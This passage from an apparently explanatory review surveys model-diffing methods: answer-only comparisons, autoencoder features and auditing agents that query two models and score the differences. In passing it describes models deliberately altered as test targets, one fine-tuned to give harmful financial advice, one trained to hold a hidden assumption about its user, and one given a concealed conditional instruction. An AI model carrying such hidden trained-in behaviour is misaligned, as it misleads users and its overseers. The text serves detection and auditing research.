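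The larger models' advantage on unusual spellings may be a small capability gap. Differences in predicting tabs and commas reflect the training data more than capability. A useful check would be to run BehaviorBox on two models with a known capability gap, such as the transformer and Hyena models whose difference in loss came almost entirely from recall tokens. The method might miss this gap because it groups words largely by meaning and context, and recall tokens can be words of any kind.

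### Comparing only the answers

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' written answers. In the simpler one, a language model describes how two answers to the same prompt differ, and software groups the descriptions into hypotheses such as "Model A uses more tables". The other passes the answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers. These features describe the text, not the internals of the compared models.

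The researchers used 1,000 prompts from real conversations to produce hypotheses and 500 others to test them. For each test prompt, a language model judged whether the behaviour was stronger in the predicted model, stronger in the other, or absent. If these happened on $n_+$, $n_-$ and $n_0$ prompts, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n_+ + n_- + n_0} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

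Accuracy and frequency are both needed to judge a hypothesis. Kempf and colleagues tested a Qwen model that others had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts.

The two methods did about equally well on these measures, but the simpler one usually described behaviour, while the other often described symbols. For instance, when the researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method found more tables in the newer version and the other found more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. A third method, which looked for the tokens on which two models' probabilities differed most, also found mainly formatting differences.

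Neither of the main methods found the intended change in a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is a woman. The prompts rarely led to responses that would show this assumption. They could miss capability gaps for the same reason. For example, they would be unlikely to reveal the retrieval gap between Pythia and Mamba, because ordinary conversations rarely include a 70-entry phone book.

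The simpler method found that this Gemma model invented facts more often, with an accuracy of 72% and a frequency of 26.5%. This could be a capability gap, but the finding depends on a language model's judgment of which answer contains more false statements. The fine-tuned model's shorter answers and occasional broken output may also have influenced the judge. Testing the models on questions with known answers would give a more reliable result.

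### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts limits what a comparison can find. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built agents that choose the prompts. An agent starts from one of 50 simple requests, such as solving an equation or writing a haiku. It has up to ten turns to send prompts to both models, with up to five answers per model at a time. Its instructions are to assume the models are identical, look for a consistent difference, try to disprove it, and report "no difference" if the evidence is weak.

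The team first gave the agents two copies of the same model, so any difference the agents reported was false. The rate of false reports was low. This control is easy to run with any of the methods in this section, and it would be especially useful for the reserved features of Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder.

In another test, one copy received a hidden instruction that applied only to some prompts, such as to answer in French when the prompt was under 30 words. The agents often found the behaviour but were worse at working out when it occurred. For subtle changes, such as different code indentation, they almost always did better than agents that could question only one model.

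The team then compared three pairs of Gemini models. For each pair, 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro selected the three most interesting. Most of the nine selected findings concern style or refusals. For example, one model uses emojis to sound enthusiastic, and another gives most of its fictional heroes the name Elias Thorne. When asked for a fast way to compute Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro choose different but correct algorithms.

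Two differences between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash look more like capability gaps. When a prompt asks for exactly 37 words or 41 characters, Gemini 3 Flash reportedly meets the required length every time in natural sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash often misses it and resorts to fragments. Gemini 3 Flash also notices missing indentation in two lines of Python code, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reads them as one line and finds no error.

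The agent attributes the second difference to how Gemini 2.5 Flash treats line breaks in a prompt. The models' answers alone can't show whether software removes the line break before the text reaches the network. If it does, the failure isn't evidence that the model is worse at finding bugs.

### From a candidate to a capability gap

The finding about exact lengths is the best candidate for a capability difference from these searches, because software can score it without a judge. But an agent's sample is small, and a model that succeeds five times out of five could still have a true success rate as low as 55%. The finding is also one of nearly 50 for this pair, which makes a lucky result more likely.

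A proper test would give both models the same several hundred new prompts, varied in length and topic, and analyse the results as pairs. It should also vary how much the models reason before they answer, because Gemini 3 Flash may have counted the words more often in its reasoning, which the agents didn't see. If the gap disappeared when neither model could reason first, it would come from how the models use their reasoning, and looking for better counting inside a single step of the network would be misguided.

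If the gap remained, the next step would be to intervene on the models, but outside researchers can't do this because Google doesn't publish the weights of either one. They could instead study a similar ability in Gemma 2 2B, where Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder to find a feature for the requested length of a response. Removing this feature from the chat model should lower its score on exact lengths but leave its other scores largely unchanged. Adding it to the base model would show how much of the gap between the base and chat models it closes.

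The feature may only represent whether the user wants a short or a long answer. In that case, removing it would change the average length of the answers without affecting how precisely the model can match a target length. The score should therefore include both the average length and the error on each prompt.
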